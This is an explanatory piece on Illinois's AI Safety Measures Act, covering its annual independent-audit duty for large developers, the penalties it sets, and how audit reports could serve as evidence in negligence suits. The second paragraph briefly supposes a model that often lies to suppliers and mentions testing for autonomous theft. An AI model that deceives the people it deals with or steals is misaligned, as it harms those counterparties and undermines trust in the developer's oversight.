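Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, this duty begins in 2028. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's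 fee can't depend on its findings.

Unlike alignment audits, these audits check whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirements, including the developer's own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer promised to test for autonomous theft and didn't, the auditor should report the omission. If the developer tested as promised and found that its model often lies to suppliers, the auditor might find nothing wrong.

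The auditor's report could still help a claimant show that the developer ignored its own safety procedures, because the auditor has to describe any material deviation from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy and keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The full version is exempt from disclosure under public-records law, but that exemption doesn't by itself prevent a court from ordering the developer to produce it in a lawsuit.

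Victims can't sue a developer just for breaking the Act. Only the state's attorney general can seek its penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the Act preserves all existing rights and remedies, so a person injured by a model can still sue for negligence. A court might then treat a missing audit as evidence of negligence, as courts often do when a defendant has broken a safety statute. If the developer did have the audit, it can't destroy the report to avoid the evidence, and it can't hire an auditor whose pay depends on a favorable result.
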